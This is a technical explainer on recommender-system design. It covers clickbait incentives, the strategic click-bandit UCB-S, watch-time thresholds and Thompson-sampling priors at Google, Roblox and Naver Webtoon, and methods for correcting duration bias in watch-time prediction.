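Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. Each had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. The researchers used the anger that readers saw in a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 4, to measure tricks, and the number of favourites to measure quality. They then calculated rank correlations between the two:

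| Tweets | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

These correlations are all positive but weak, and all except the last are statistically significant. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that people may use the anger scale differently. In the personalised feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either group alone, probably in part because political tweets are both angrier and more popular.

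A bigger problem is that favourites are also a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, angry tweets will have more of them whether or not their writers put in more work. The data are consistent with the model, but also with quality and tricks being unrelated. A better test would use a measure of quality that does not depend on readers' reactions, such as the expert ratings in the news studies above.

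### Which assumptions matter

The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. That assumption suits offensive tweets better than clickbait, which works because people can't judge it before they click. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues reinterpret the condition so that a user with negative utility quits the platform instead of declining to click. This is a much slower check on creators, because one bad video rarely makes anyone leave YouTube.

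That result depends mostly on the assumption that some engagement comes from things users dislike. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala et al., 2024) instead defines a user's utility as equal to engagement, so clickbait cannot arise. In the paper's experiments, both creators and users did best when the platform showed each user the closest match, with as little randomness as possible. The two models disagree about engagement mainly because of this difference in assumptions. Which one fits a platform better depends on how much of its engagement comes from tricks, and theory alone can't settle that.

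Each creator in the game also makes exactly one item, whereas real creators decide how much to produce. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which creators on a video platform made significantly more videos after getting extra exposure, with no loss of quality. But extra output can lower the share of good content when producers aim it at the metric. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes producers who study what wins a video its first trial viewers, mainly the cover and the opening three seconds, and mass-produce videos to match. When new content triples in its toy model and all of the added videos just pass the platform's bar, good content makes up only about 7% of the top pool.

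Removing the reward for engagement does not guarantee good content either. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), quality collapses when a platform matches viewers to their favourite category regardless of quality, because creators have no reason to make an effort. Showing only items above a minimum quality restores the incentive, if the platform can measure quality.

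### A bandit that punishes exaggeration

*Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) adds creators to the bandit problem. In its "strategic click-bandit", each arm is an item whose creator chooses its click rate, s, before learning begins, for example by designing the thumbnail. Creators want as many clicks as possible. After each click, the platform observes a reward whose average, μ (mu), reflects the item's true value. The creator can't change μ.

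The platform's benefit from showing an item could be simply s × μ, much like the product of P(click) and P(satisfied | click) in the previous section. The platform would then always want more clicks, and so would the creators, so there would be no conflict. Kleine Buening and colleagues think that platforms also care whether the click rate matches the item's value, and add a penalty for the difference:

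u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

The parameter λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 5, the platform's ideal click rate is 1.1μ. For an item with μ = 0.8, the ideal rate is 0.88, which gives a benefit of 0.672 per impression. The item's creator would prefer a click rate of 1, which would reduce the benefit to 0.600.

A platform that ignores this incentive can do badly even if it knows every s and μ. Suppose the second-best item has μ = 0.7, so its benefit to the platform is at most about 0.51. A platform that always picks the item with the highest benefit will still show the first item when its click rate is 1. The creator of that item therefore has no reason to lower the click rate, and the platform loses 0.072 on every impression, however long it runs.

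To prevent this, Kleine Buening and colleagues designed UCB-S, a version of the upper confidence bound method with a screening rule:

1. Among the arms still in play, show the one whose post-click reward is highest at the optimistic end of its plausible range.
2. Record whether the user clicks and, after a click, the reward.
3. Update the plausible ranges for that arm's s and μ.
4. If no click rate in the first range is ideal for any value in the second, drop the arm for good.

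If the system has dropped every arm, it chooses among them all at random. The ranges are wide, so an honest creator is very unlikely to be dropped by mistake, but the system is also slow to catch one who exaggerates. With 50,000 rounds and the item above at a click rate of 1, the ranges separate after about 6,600 impressions. At the click rates of a few percent that are normal on YouTube, separation would take far longer, because the system learns about μ only from clicks.

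The guarantee holds in every equilibrium among the creators. With K arms and T rounds, total regret grows no faster than √(KT log T). Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the total loss, so the loss per impression shrinks towards zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The creators of the best items stay closest to the ideal click rate, because they have the most impressions to lose and the system has the most data on them. Creators of weaker items can exaggerate more, but the system rarely shows those items.

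The team also simulated four creators who adjusted their click rates over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds, starting from a click rate of 1. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed near 1. Under UCB-S, the creator of the best item moved close to the ideal, and the others finished further from it. UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB at first, because it dropped the exaggerating arms and then had to choose at random, but it did much better once the creators had adapted.

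The guarantee covers creators who choose a click rate once and keep it. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether UCB-S still works when creators change their thumbnails over time, and whether some method could make honesty the best choice whatever the other creators do. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) achieves the second goal in a related problem, but it uses bonuses, whereas UCB-S requires no payments. On a real platform, a creator could also escape a permanent ban by uploading the video again.

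Besides manipulating the click rate, creators can mislead a recommender by misreporting the features of their items, which *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) studies. The Reply Girls did something similar when they copied tags.

The most doubtful assumption is that μ is fixed. In the running example, A's clickers are satisfied less often than B's although both thumbnails lead to the same video, so the thumbnail changes μ. In the click-bandit, a more tempting thumbnail brings in more people who are just as satisfied, and only the added penalty discourages exaggeration. Creators can also raise the post-click reward without improving the video. If that reward is minutes watched, they can pad the video, and UCB-S would keep the padded video as long as its click rate matched the inflated reward.

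## How does a watch-time threshold replace the click?

A platform can reward watching and still keep the yes-or-no outcome that makes the Beta update simple. It chooses a threshold, such as 30 seconds, and counts an impression as a success only if the viewer watches for at least that long. A successful impression is a qualified view. Companies use their own names for it, including "valid read" at WeChat, "long dwell" at LinkedIn and "qualified play" on Roblox.

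In some feeds, videos start playing automatically, so there is often no click to count. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video autoplays on the home page. It separately counts "engaged views", which require a person to click or keep watching past the first few seconds. Creators still qualify for earnings through engaged views (YouTube, 2026, *What are 'Engaged' Views on YouTube?*).

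### The same update with a new definition of success

Let T be the time a person watches after an impression, with T = 0 if they never start the video, and let τ (tau) be the threshold. The reward is

Y = 1 if T ≥ τ, and Y = 0 otherwise

Each impression is still a Bernoulli trial. The unknown rate θ is now the probability that an impression leads to a qualified view. If people have to click to watch, that probability is

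θ = P(click) × P(T ≥ τ | click)

The derivation of the Beta posterior assumed only that each impression has two possible outcomes and that the success rate is fixed. Both assumptions still hold with a watch-time threshold. After s qualified views in n impressions, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + s, b + n − s), as it did with clicks. Thompson sampling also runs as before, except that the system has to wait until the viewer reaches the threshold or leaves before it records the result.

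For thumbnails A and B, suppose for now that a threshold of 30 seconds separates the satisfied clickers perfectly from the disappointed ones. A then has 25 qualified views in 1,000 impressions and B has 36. Starting from Beta(1, 1):

| Success means | A | B | Posterior for A | Posterior for B | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click | 100 | 60 | Beta(101, 901) | Beta(61, 941) | under 0.1% |
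| A qualified view | 25 | 36 | Beta(26, 976) | Beta(37, 965) | about 92% |

### Why count per impression and not per click?

Dividing qualified views by impressions measures what each showing brings in, which matters because the platform has a limited number of places on the page. Dividing by clicks measures only what happens after the click. That share is 25% for A and 60% for B. Suppose a video D, with a dull thumbnail, gets only 10 clicks in 1,000 impressions, and 8 of those people stay. D has the highest share, at 80%, but it produces only 8 qualified views where B would have produced 36.

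In *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation*, Florian, Drdák and colleagues (2020) tested recommenders for a box of videos on the home page of Seznam, a Czech web portal with 3.5 million daily users. They trained three models to predict watch time using only videos that people had clicked on, which left out the people who didn't click. In live tests, these models had about half the click-through rate of a model trained on clicks. Total watch time was also lower, at 51% to 77% of the click model's level, even though the three models were trained to predict watch time. Two of the three favoured videos that were about three to four times as long, and few people started them.

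The team then ranked videos by formulas that combined predicted watch time with the probability of a click. In the final comparison, the two best formulas raised total watch time by 26% and 28% over the click model, while click-through rate fell by 8% and 12%. Counting qualified views per impression already accounts for the probability of a click, because every impression the user scrolls past counts as a failure.

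### Less bias, more variance

As with the satisfied views earlier, B's lead in qualified views is only about 1.4 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for A's lead in clicks. The posteriors are narrower than for clicks, with standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points, but the difference between the means has shrunk much more, from 4.0 points to 1.1.

The distance in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of impressions, so matching the certainty of clicks would take (3.29/1.41)² ≈ 5.4 times as many impressions, or about 5,400 for each thumbnail.

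Switching from clicks to qualified views trades bias for variance, because qualified views are noisier but reflect satisfaction more accurately. In this example, the trade is worthwhile long before the platform has 5,400 impressions. With 1,000 impressions each of A and B, a sampler that rewards qualified views shows B about 92% of the time and gets about 35 satisfied views per 1,000 impressions. A sampler that rewards clicks shows A almost every time and gets 25.

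A threshold can also be the worse choice. If 60% of A's clickers stayed as well, A would lead on both measures, and its lead could be established from clicks with a little over half as many impressions as the threshold would need. A threshold is most useful when people's reactions after the click vary a lot between items and the items get enough impressions for a rarer signal to accumulate.

### Choosing the threshold

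A threshold of zero would count every click as a success, and a very high one would leave almost no successes to learn from. The invented figures below show how the comparison might change if both thumbnails led to a 12-minute video.

| Threshold | Successes for A | Successes for B | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any click | 100 | 60 | under 0.1% |
| 5 seconds | 70 | 54 | about 7% |
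| 30 seconds | 25 | 36 | about 92% |
| 10 minutes | 4 | 7 | about 81% |

With a 5-second threshold, A still wins because many of its disappointed clickers have not left yet. With a 10-minute threshold, B's relative lead is larger, but so few people watch that long that the result could easily be due to chance.

Engineers often set the threshold using the distribution of viewing times. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, did this for articles in WeChat's Top Stories. The logarithm of dwell time roughly followed a bell curve, and they placed the threshold one standard deviation below its mean, at about 15 seconds. 19% of clicks had shorter dwell times.

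Two exceptions are meant to keep both people who skim and items that are naturally short in the training data. A click also counts as a valid read if the user has clicked on fewer than seven items in the past week, or if the visit is longer than the shortest tenth of visits to the same item. Visits under 5 seconds never count. About 90% of valid reads qualified through the main threshold, 3% through the exception for light users and 7% through the exception for short items.

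In a seven-day test on nearly 5 million users, training on valid reads raised click-through rate by 1.9%, even though the model no longer treated every click as a success. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to better articles. Total reading time was somewhat lower than with the old model, which they accepted because that model had overemphasized very long visits.

According to *LiRank*, fixed thresholds did not suit LinkedIn's long-dwell signal because they couldn't adapt as members' preferences changed and risked favouring content that people naturally spend longer on. LinkedIn therefore grouped posts by content type, position in the feed and platform, and set each group's threshold at a percentile of its dwell times, such as the 90th. It remeasures these distributions daily. A percentile makes different kinds of posts comparable, but it can't detect a general decline, because if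 every post in a group became duller, the threshold would drop and the top tenth would still pass.

LinkedIn's search engine for posts also sets a separate threshold, in seconds, for each type of post. *Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024) explains that the engine uses dwell time instead of likes and comments because people hesitate to react to old posts or posts by strangers, even when they read them.

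The right threshold also depends on what the engineers want to filter out. To catch accidental ad clicks, Tolomei and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each mobile app and got a median of 2.1 seconds. That is long enough to remove accidental clicks, but a viewer disappointed by clickbait may well stay longer. Video thresholds must also account for length, since nobody can watch a 20-second clip for 30 seconds, and some platforms adjust them accordingly.

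### What a threshold discards

Once a viewer passes the threshold, nothing else they do affects Y. Suppose 30 people watch one video for 35 seconds each, and 30 people watch another for its full ten minutes. If each video had 1,000 impressions, both have the posterior Beta(31, 971), so the sampler does not favor either one.

A threshold ignores any viewing time beyond it, which is sometimes useful. A person who falls asleep in front of a three-hour stream counts as one success, the same as someone who watches a short clip, whereas in a total of minutes that person could outweigh hundreds of others. A threshold also gives creators less reason to pad a video past that point, but it gives them a strong reason to work on the opening and less reason to care about the rest.

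A smoother curve can keep some of the information that a threshold discards. Xie and colleagues argue that an increase in reading time from 1 second to 15 matters much more than one from 601 to 615, so they weight valid reads by a function that rises steeply around 15 seconds and then flattens. With their settings, a 30-second read gets about 53% of the maximum weight, a 60-second read about 86%, and anything beyond 200 seconds practically all of it. Adding these weights raised the gain in click-through rate from 1.9% to 2.6%. However, the simple Beta counts need some change to handle weighted rewards, which aren't yes-or-no.

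The threshold also hides differences among failures. Of A's 975 failures, 900 came from people who scrolled past and 75 from people who clicked and left disappointed. The update adds 1 to b in either case, although the second group had a worse experience. Roblox's search and discovery system handles this with a separate measure. Its documentation lists the share of new players who leave after a short first session as a negative signal, with cutoffs at 60 and 180 seconds.

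### The 30-second rule in web search

The best-studied threshold comes from web search, where researchers have long treated a click as satisfied if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. They usually trace the rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005). The team used a browser add-on to collect satisfaction ratings from people as they searched, and found that people's behavior correlated strongly with their satisfaction.

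Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that one threshold could suit everybody. In *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), Kelly and Belkin followed seven people's online reading for fourteen weeks and asked each person which task a document belonged to and how useful it was. They found no general, direct relationship between usefulness and the time a document stayed on screen. White and Kelly later tested thresholds tailored to the task and to the user.

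*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples that the 30-second rule misclassifies. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and human assessors judged the searcher dissatisfied. Someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parmesan was satisfied after only 19 seconds.

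To measure how common such errors are, the researchers had assessors judge real clicks from the logs of a large search engine. The assessors rated about 83% of the clicks as satisfied, so the researchers discarded satisfied clicks at random until there were 1,602 of each kind. Guessing on this balanced set would be right half the time. A model that used only the dwell time was right 56.8% of the time. The best model also used the topic, the difficulty of the page and the dwell times typical of similar clicks, and it was right 80.9% of the time.

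Kim and colleagues also found that a click became more likely to be satisfied than not at around 160 seconds for easy pages and over 200 for difficult ones. These numbers come from a second data set, which had equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks and counted a click as dissatisfied if the person then rephrased the search. Most real clicks are satisfied, so the true crossing points would be much lower, and these numbers would not make better thresholds. The difference between easy and difficult pages is more informative, and suggests that any single cutoff is unfair to some pages.

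Other attempts to use the rule have had modest results. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) tested whether the words people added to their next search were more similar to pages they had visited for longer. The similarity rose slightly with dwell time but varied too much to support a conclusion, and it did not clearly improve at 30 seconds. For news, *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application* (2020) cites earlier work in which a 52-second threshold improved estimates of which articles people liked, although a short visit can also satisfy a news reader.

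Errors like these could undo the threshold's advantage in the running example. Let h be the share of satisfied clickers who pass the threshold, and f the share of disappointed clickers who pass. Per 1,000 impressions, A gets 25h + 75f qualified views and B gets 36h + 24f. B leads only if f is less than about 22% of h.

The model that used only dwell time correctly identified 52% of satisfied clicks and misclassified 38% of dissatisfied ones as satisfied. At those rates, thumbnail A would get about 42 qualified views and thumbnail B about 28. At the best model's rates of 80% and 18%, each would get about 33.

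A video platform can probably do better than that. Search engines usually estimate dwell time from the gap before the next click, which includes time the searcher spends away from the page, whereas a video player records actual playback. Someone who expected a fight and got a man talking in his living room also has little reason to keep watching. Still, a threshold has to be quite accurate to overcome A's large lead in clicks, and an engineer can't measure that accuracy without asking some viewers whether they were satisfied.

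### Google's thumbnail bandit

Han and colleagues describe a Google system that uses a thresholded reward at a very large scale. Many people upload short videos without choosing a thumbnail, and the platform used to take one frame from the middle. The new system divides each video into equal segments, discards blurred frames and keeps the frame in each segment that a vision model rates best-looking. These frames, fewer than ten per video, are the arms. An impression counts as a success if it leads to a "qualified discovery visit or sustained playback", and as a failure if the person ignores the video or skips it immediately. The paper doesn't give the threshold in seconds.

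The bandit chooses a video's frame only after the recommender has ranked the videos, so all of that video's frames are considered for the same place on the page. Position therefore can't give one frame an advantage over another.

For the first test, the team assigned a small share of users, such as 5%, to the bandit and showed a control group the usual middle frame. Every arm started from Beta(1, 1). After several weeks, the team compared the two groups over the latest seven days. It also tested a version that chose among the candidate frames at random.

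| Change from a fixed thumbnail | Thompson sampling | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied click-through rate | +1.72% | −0.86% |
| Satisfied visits | +0.78% | −0.33% |
| Satisfied users | +0.68% | −0.28% |
| Satisfied engagement | +3.23% | −0.97% |

Choosing at random from the same frames did worse than making no choice at all, so the gains must come from learning which frames work. Better candidates alone achieved little, as the four metrics rose by less than 0.1% each when the team used the improved vision model to pick a single fixed frame. The bandit's gains grew during the test and again after the full launch, because more traffic let it settle on good frames sooner.

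The large gains came before the team added the priors based on image quality, which the paper's abstract emphasises. After launch, the team tested these priors together with a reward that gave more weight to recent results. The combination raised satisfied click-through rate by a further 0.11%, mostly on new uploads, but the change in satisfied engagement was too small to distinguish from zero. This test doesn't show how much of the 0.11% came from the priors.

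A flat prior gives every frame the same unrealistic expected success rate. This probably did little harm here because all of a video's frames start together, so none has an advantage.

The results are strong evidence that a bandit can learn from a thresholded reward on billions of videos. They don't show that the threshold was better than clicks, because the team reports no version that rewarded clicks alone. The "satisfied" metrics also closely resemble the reward, since both depend on longer watching, and the paper reports no survey of viewers.

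### Roblox and priors for rare successes

On Roblox, developers upload several thumbnails for a game, and a bandit chooses which one to show on the home page. The reward is a qualified play, a session that lasts longer than a set time. Roblox defines the qualified play-through rate for developers as the number of qualified plays divided by impressions.

Developers often add a thumbnail while the old ones are still in use. As with thumbnail C, a flat prior gives the new arm a large advantage over arms with long records. If an established arm has a success rate of θ, a draw from Beta(1, 1) beats it with probability 1 − θ. The new arm would win about 96% of the time against B's 3.6% rate of qualified views, compared with 90% against A's click-through rate. Stricter definitions of success lower θ, which makes a flat prior more harmful.

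After about 80 impressions without a success, the new arm would beat B only about one time in twenty, but Roblox's results arrive three to seven hours late.

The correction by Zhao and colleagues starts from the current leader and works backwards:

1. Choose ε (epsilon), the probability that the new arm's draw should beat the leader's.
2. Choose the weight of the prior as a fraction r of the leader's impressions. If the leader has had n impressions, the prior counts as nr impressions.
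3. Find the prior mean q that makes the probability equal to ε. Approximating the Beta distributions by bell curves turns this into a quadratic equation for q.
4. Start the new arm at Beta(nrq, nr(1 − q)), and add the same prior to the leader's counts so that the comparison is fair.

Suppose B leads with 360 qualified views in 10,000 impressions. With ε = 10% and r = 0.1, the prior counts as 1,000 impressions and q is about 2.8%, so the new arm starts at roughly Beta(28, 972). It gets about a tenth of the traffic, compared with 96% under a flat prior. A good thumbnail can still catch up quickly. If the new arm's true rate were 6%, its posterior mean would overtake B's after about 290 impressions of its own.

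The particular formula may matter less than avoiding the flat prior. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a much cruder rule sent 3% of traffic to the new arm for one batch and then returned to ordinary Thompson sampling. It earned a total reward of 8,762, against 8,798 for the best version of their prior, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The live test ran for 20 days. The team assigned whole games to each version instead of individual users, because all players of a game contribute to the same bandit. It compared the groups' changes over time to account for differences between the games.

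| | Old system | New prior, ε = 3% | New prior, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in qualified play-through rate | – | +0.20% | +0.19% |
| Regretted impressions | 64.1% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| New thumbnail became the winner | – | 71.65% | 71.73% |

The share of regretted impressions, which are those that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner, was a relative 21% lower with ε = 10% than with ε = 3%. New thumbnails won equally often with either setting, so even 3% of the traffic was enough to discover good ones. Roblox launched the 10% version partly because the bandit settled faster and partly because of developers' reactions. They could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and felt their new thumbnails weren't getting a chance.

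Some of the improvement must come from keeping the old thumbnails' history. Roblox's *Thumbnail personalization now remembers your existing winning thumbnails* explains that each new test used to split the traffic evenly, so previous winners had to be tested again. Both versions used the same kind of reward, as at Google, so comparing them shows how to learn efficiently from qualified plays but not whether qualified plays are a better goal than clicks.

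### A comment recommender that still rewards clicks

Not every recent system has moved to a threshold. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature on the South Korean comics platform Naver Webtoon that shows people other readers' comments to interest them in a series. Its bandit counts a click on the comment as a success. The team also records whether the person then reads the comic, but doesn't include this in the reward.

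The team tested three priors for four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users each. One was flat. The other two used a language model to score every comment before anyone had seen it, and gave that score the weight of 40 impressions. The "gender prior" adjusted the score for how men or women might respond. The "content prior" raised it for comments that expressed what was distinctive about the series. Multiplying the click-through rate by the share of clickers who went on to read gives the number of reads per impression:

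| Prior | Click-through rate | Clickers who read | Reads per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.819% | 41.1% | 7.5 |
| Gender | 1.846% | 41.6% | 7.7 |
| Content | 1.716% | 41.7% | 7.1 |

The content prior lowered click-through rate by 5.7%, while the share of clickers who read rose by 1.4%, just missing statistical significance. Lee and colleagues suggest that a comment about a specific quality of the comic attracts fewer people but the right ones. Even so, the content prior produced about 4% fewer reads per impression than the flat prior. It therefore ranked first by the share of clickers who read but last by reads per impression.

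The language model's priors were also too optimistic. Its instructions put the click-through rate of a typical comment at 10% to 30% before any adjustment, but actual rates were below 2%. This mattered less than it would on Roblox, because most comments were new and had similarly inflated priors. The priors helped most for comments with 10 to 49 impressions, where the gender prior raised click-through rate by 9.5% and the content prior raised it by 7.8%. Beyond 200 impressions, the content prior lowered it by 4.2%.

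Rewarding reads would have matched the feature's purpose better, but there may have been too little data to learn from them. In the platform's logs, the median comment got 12 impressions in seven days, and the bandit keeps only the last seven days of results. At the flat prior's rates, such a comment would get a click about once every five weeks and a read about once every eleven weeks.

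## How is watch time predicted, and how does video length distort it?

To rank videos, many platforms predict how many seconds a person will watch, rather than whether they will watch past a threshold. A model predicts this from features of the person, the video and the occasion, such as the time of day. It can therefore estimate watch time for a video with hardly any data, whereas a bandit that keeps separate counts for each video has to learn about each one from scratch.

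The quantity to predict is the expected watch time per impression. If people have to click to watch, it is

E[T] = P(click) × E[T | click]

Suppose thumbnails A and B each get 1,000 impressions. A gets 100 clicks, with an average of 50 seconds watched per click, while B gets 60 clicks, with an average of 120 seconds. A then brings in 5,000 seconds of watch time, or 5.0 seconds per impression, and B brings in 7,200, or 7.2 per impression.

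### YouTube's weighted logistic regression

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube predicted watch time with a method normally used for yes-or-no outcomes. Researchers still use the method as a baseline.

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, in this case a click. In training, YouTube weighted each clicked impression by the number of seconds watched and gave each impression without a click a weight of 1.

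To see what the model then learns, take N impressions that have the same features, so that the model must give them all the same probability q. Suppose k of them led to clicks and the clickers watched for S seconds in total. Training looks for the q that maximises the weighted log-likelihood:

S ln q + (N − k) ln(1 − q)

At the maximum, S/q = (N − k)/(1 − q), so the odds are

q/(1 − q) = S/(N − k)

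Dividing the top and bottom of the right-hand side by N gives

q/(1 − q) = (S/N)/(1 − k/N) = E[T]/(1 − p)

where p is the click-through rate. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube's servers only had to take its exponential to get a prediction in seconds.

For thumbnail B, the odds are 7,200/940 = 7.66, about 6% above the true mean of 7.2 seconds. For A, they are 5,000/900 = 5.56, which is 11% too high. The overestimate grows with the click-through rate, so it favours items that attract more clicks. If A's clickers watched for 70 seconds each, A's true mean would be 7.0 seconds, slightly below B's, but its odds would be 7.78, so A would rank first.

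At ordinary click-through rates, the error from using the odds to approximate mean watch time matters only when two items are nearly tied. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* checks the approximation by simulation. The odds matched the true mean almost exactly when 0.1% of impressions were clicked. When half were clicked, the odds were 12.6, twice the true mean of 6.3 seconds.

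That is a problem for feeds that play videos automatically, because they have no rare clicks to use as positive examples. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, adapted the method for Kuaishou by treating the longest 40% of watch times as positives. Because p is then about 0.4, the odds are far too high as estimates of watch time, and the platform needs a second prediction, of p itself, to correct them.

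Researchers usually judge these models by their average error in seconds and by the share of pairs of views they order correctly. Random guessing would order half of the pairs correctly. On Kuaishou's data, the adapted method had an average error of 65.7 seconds, against 28.2 for a model that predicted seconds directly, but it ordered slightly more pairs correctly (69.4% against 68.4%). A recommender mainly needs the order, so a model with poor estimates in seconds can still be useful.

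### Many skips, a long tail and a peak at the end

Watch times are hard to predict partly because of how they are distributed. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined watch times at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. Across all videos, a large share were close to zero because people swiped away, and a small number were very long.

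Among videos of the same length, watch times had one peak near 3 seconds and another near the full length. Some individual videos had more peaks. A beauty video had a third from people who replayed it, and a compilation of film clips had several because viewers tended to leave when a scene ended.

Average watch time can hide when people stop watching. If 60% of viewers leave a 60-second video after 2 seconds and 40% watch to the end, the average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 60 = 25.2 seconds, although nobody stopped near that point. Another 60-second video that everyone leaves after 25 seconds has nearly the same average, but nobody finishes it. Knowing the videos' length doesn't help distinguish them because it is the same for both.

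Predicting the average also overestimates short watches and underestimates long ones. For the first video, a prediction of 25.2 seconds is 23 seconds too long for the people who leave and 35 seconds too short for those who stay. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at Kuaishou, even among videos of similar length.

Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model can predict exactly who will stay. Yang and colleagues kept the existing model unchanged and trained a second one to remove the avoidable part by multiplying the first model's predictions by a correction factor. The average error in production fell by 12.6%. Time spent per device rose by 0.2% to 0.65% in three live tests at different stages of the system.

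Average error can also be misleading. Predicting 2 seconds for everyone who sees the first video would give an average error of 23.2 seconds, while predicting the true mean would give 27.8. A model can therefore lower its error by ignoring the people who stay.

### Seconds favour long videos and percentages favour short ones

Because a video's length limits how long people can watch it, watch time doesn't depend only on how much they like it. Researchers call this distortion duration bias. Dividing by the length creates the opposite problem, since it is much easier to finish a short video. Suppose people were equally interested in these three:

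| Length | Average watch time | Share watched |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 12 seconds | 80% |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 90 seconds | 15% |

Ranking by seconds puts the longest video first, and ranking by the share watched puts it last.

In *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra (2023) analyzed a week of data from the Indian company ShareChat, covering 41 million users and 14.5 million videos in Hindi. Long videos succeeded more often when success meant watching for more than 20 seconds, while short videos succeeded more often when it meant watching more than half of the video.

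Duration bias can also grow over time. At Kuaishou, where the goal was to increase watch time, Zhan and colleagues found that impressions shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months. Those videos then supplied more of the training data, which could strengthen the bias.

Favoring long videos does not necessarily increase a platform's total viewing time. In a feed that shows one video at a time, the limit is the viewer's time rather than space on the page. Someone with ten minutes to spare could watch about seven of the long videos for 90 seconds each or twenty of the medium ones for 30 seconds each. Choosing the long videos triples the seconds per impression but leaves total viewing time the same.

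### Comparing videos of similar length

Zhan and colleagues proposed a correction called D2Q, which works as follows:

1. Sort the training data by video length and split it into equal groups, such as 30.
2. Within each group, replace every watch time by its percentile.
3. Train one model on all groups to predict the percentile from the features of the person and the video, including its length.
4. For a new impression, predict the percentile and look up how many seconds it corresponds to in that video's group.

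Percentiles stop long watches from dominating training, so predictions for short videos improve. On a test set of 135 million views, increasing the number of groups from one to 30 reduced the average error from 36.5 seconds to 26.5, but with 100 groups it was 26.8. Small groups contain too few views to give reliable percentiles.

In a 24-hour live test, each version served 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people. A refined D2Q raised total watch time by 0.75% compared with predicting seconds directly. Algorithm changes at the company typically add about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

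Because of the fourth step, D2Q still favours long videos when it ranks them. For example, the model might predict the 80th percentile for both a 15-second video and a 60-second one. If that percentile corresponds to 15 seconds of watch time in the shorter video's group and 50 seconds in the longer video's group, the longer video ranks first. Zhan and colleagues keep this advantage on purpose because they consider it natural for people to spend longer on longer videos. A platform that wanted to treat lengths equally would have to rank by percentile instead.

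### How long would people have watched?

Percentiles within a length group give everyone who finishes a video the same high score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, argue that this is wrong. If two people finish a 30-second video, the log records 30 seconds for both, even if one was about to leave and the other would have watched for two minutes had the video been longer.

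They define the counterfactual watch time C as the time a person would have watched if the video had been long enough. With a video of length d, the platform observes

T = min(C, d)

If someone leaves early, T equals C. If someone finishes, the platform knows only that C is at least d. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, and they solve it in a similar way. Training fits the model's predictions to the exact time for people who left, but only requires a predicted C above d for people who finished.

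Turning C into a measure of interest requires a theory of why people stop. In this one, each further second is worth a little less than the one before, namely ω/(w + 1) after w seconds, where ω (omega) depends on the person's interest. Each second also has a constant cost c in time and attention. People stop when the two are equal, which gives

C = ω/c − 1

With c = 0.05, a viewer with ω = 1.6 stops after 31 seconds and one with ω = 6 stops after 119 seconds. Both would finish a 30-second video, but their watch times would differ on a three-minute one.

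In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people replayed short videos more often than long ones, and among fully watched videos, longer ones drew a higher share of likes and forwards. Both patterns support the idea that short videos end before some viewers would have stopped watching.

The counterfactual model usually had a lower average error than D2Q in the team's tests. Its error was 17.4 seconds against D2Q's 18.1 on KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou, and 6.6 against 7.4 on data from a commercial platform. In a one-week live test on that platform, average watch time was 2.9% higher than with the existing system.

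Zhao, Cai and colleagues also report that their model is better at ranking videos by interest. They had no direct measure of interest, so they counted viewers as interested if they watched past a fixed time or finished a video shorter than that. This definition comes from the same theory as the model, so the result is partly circular.

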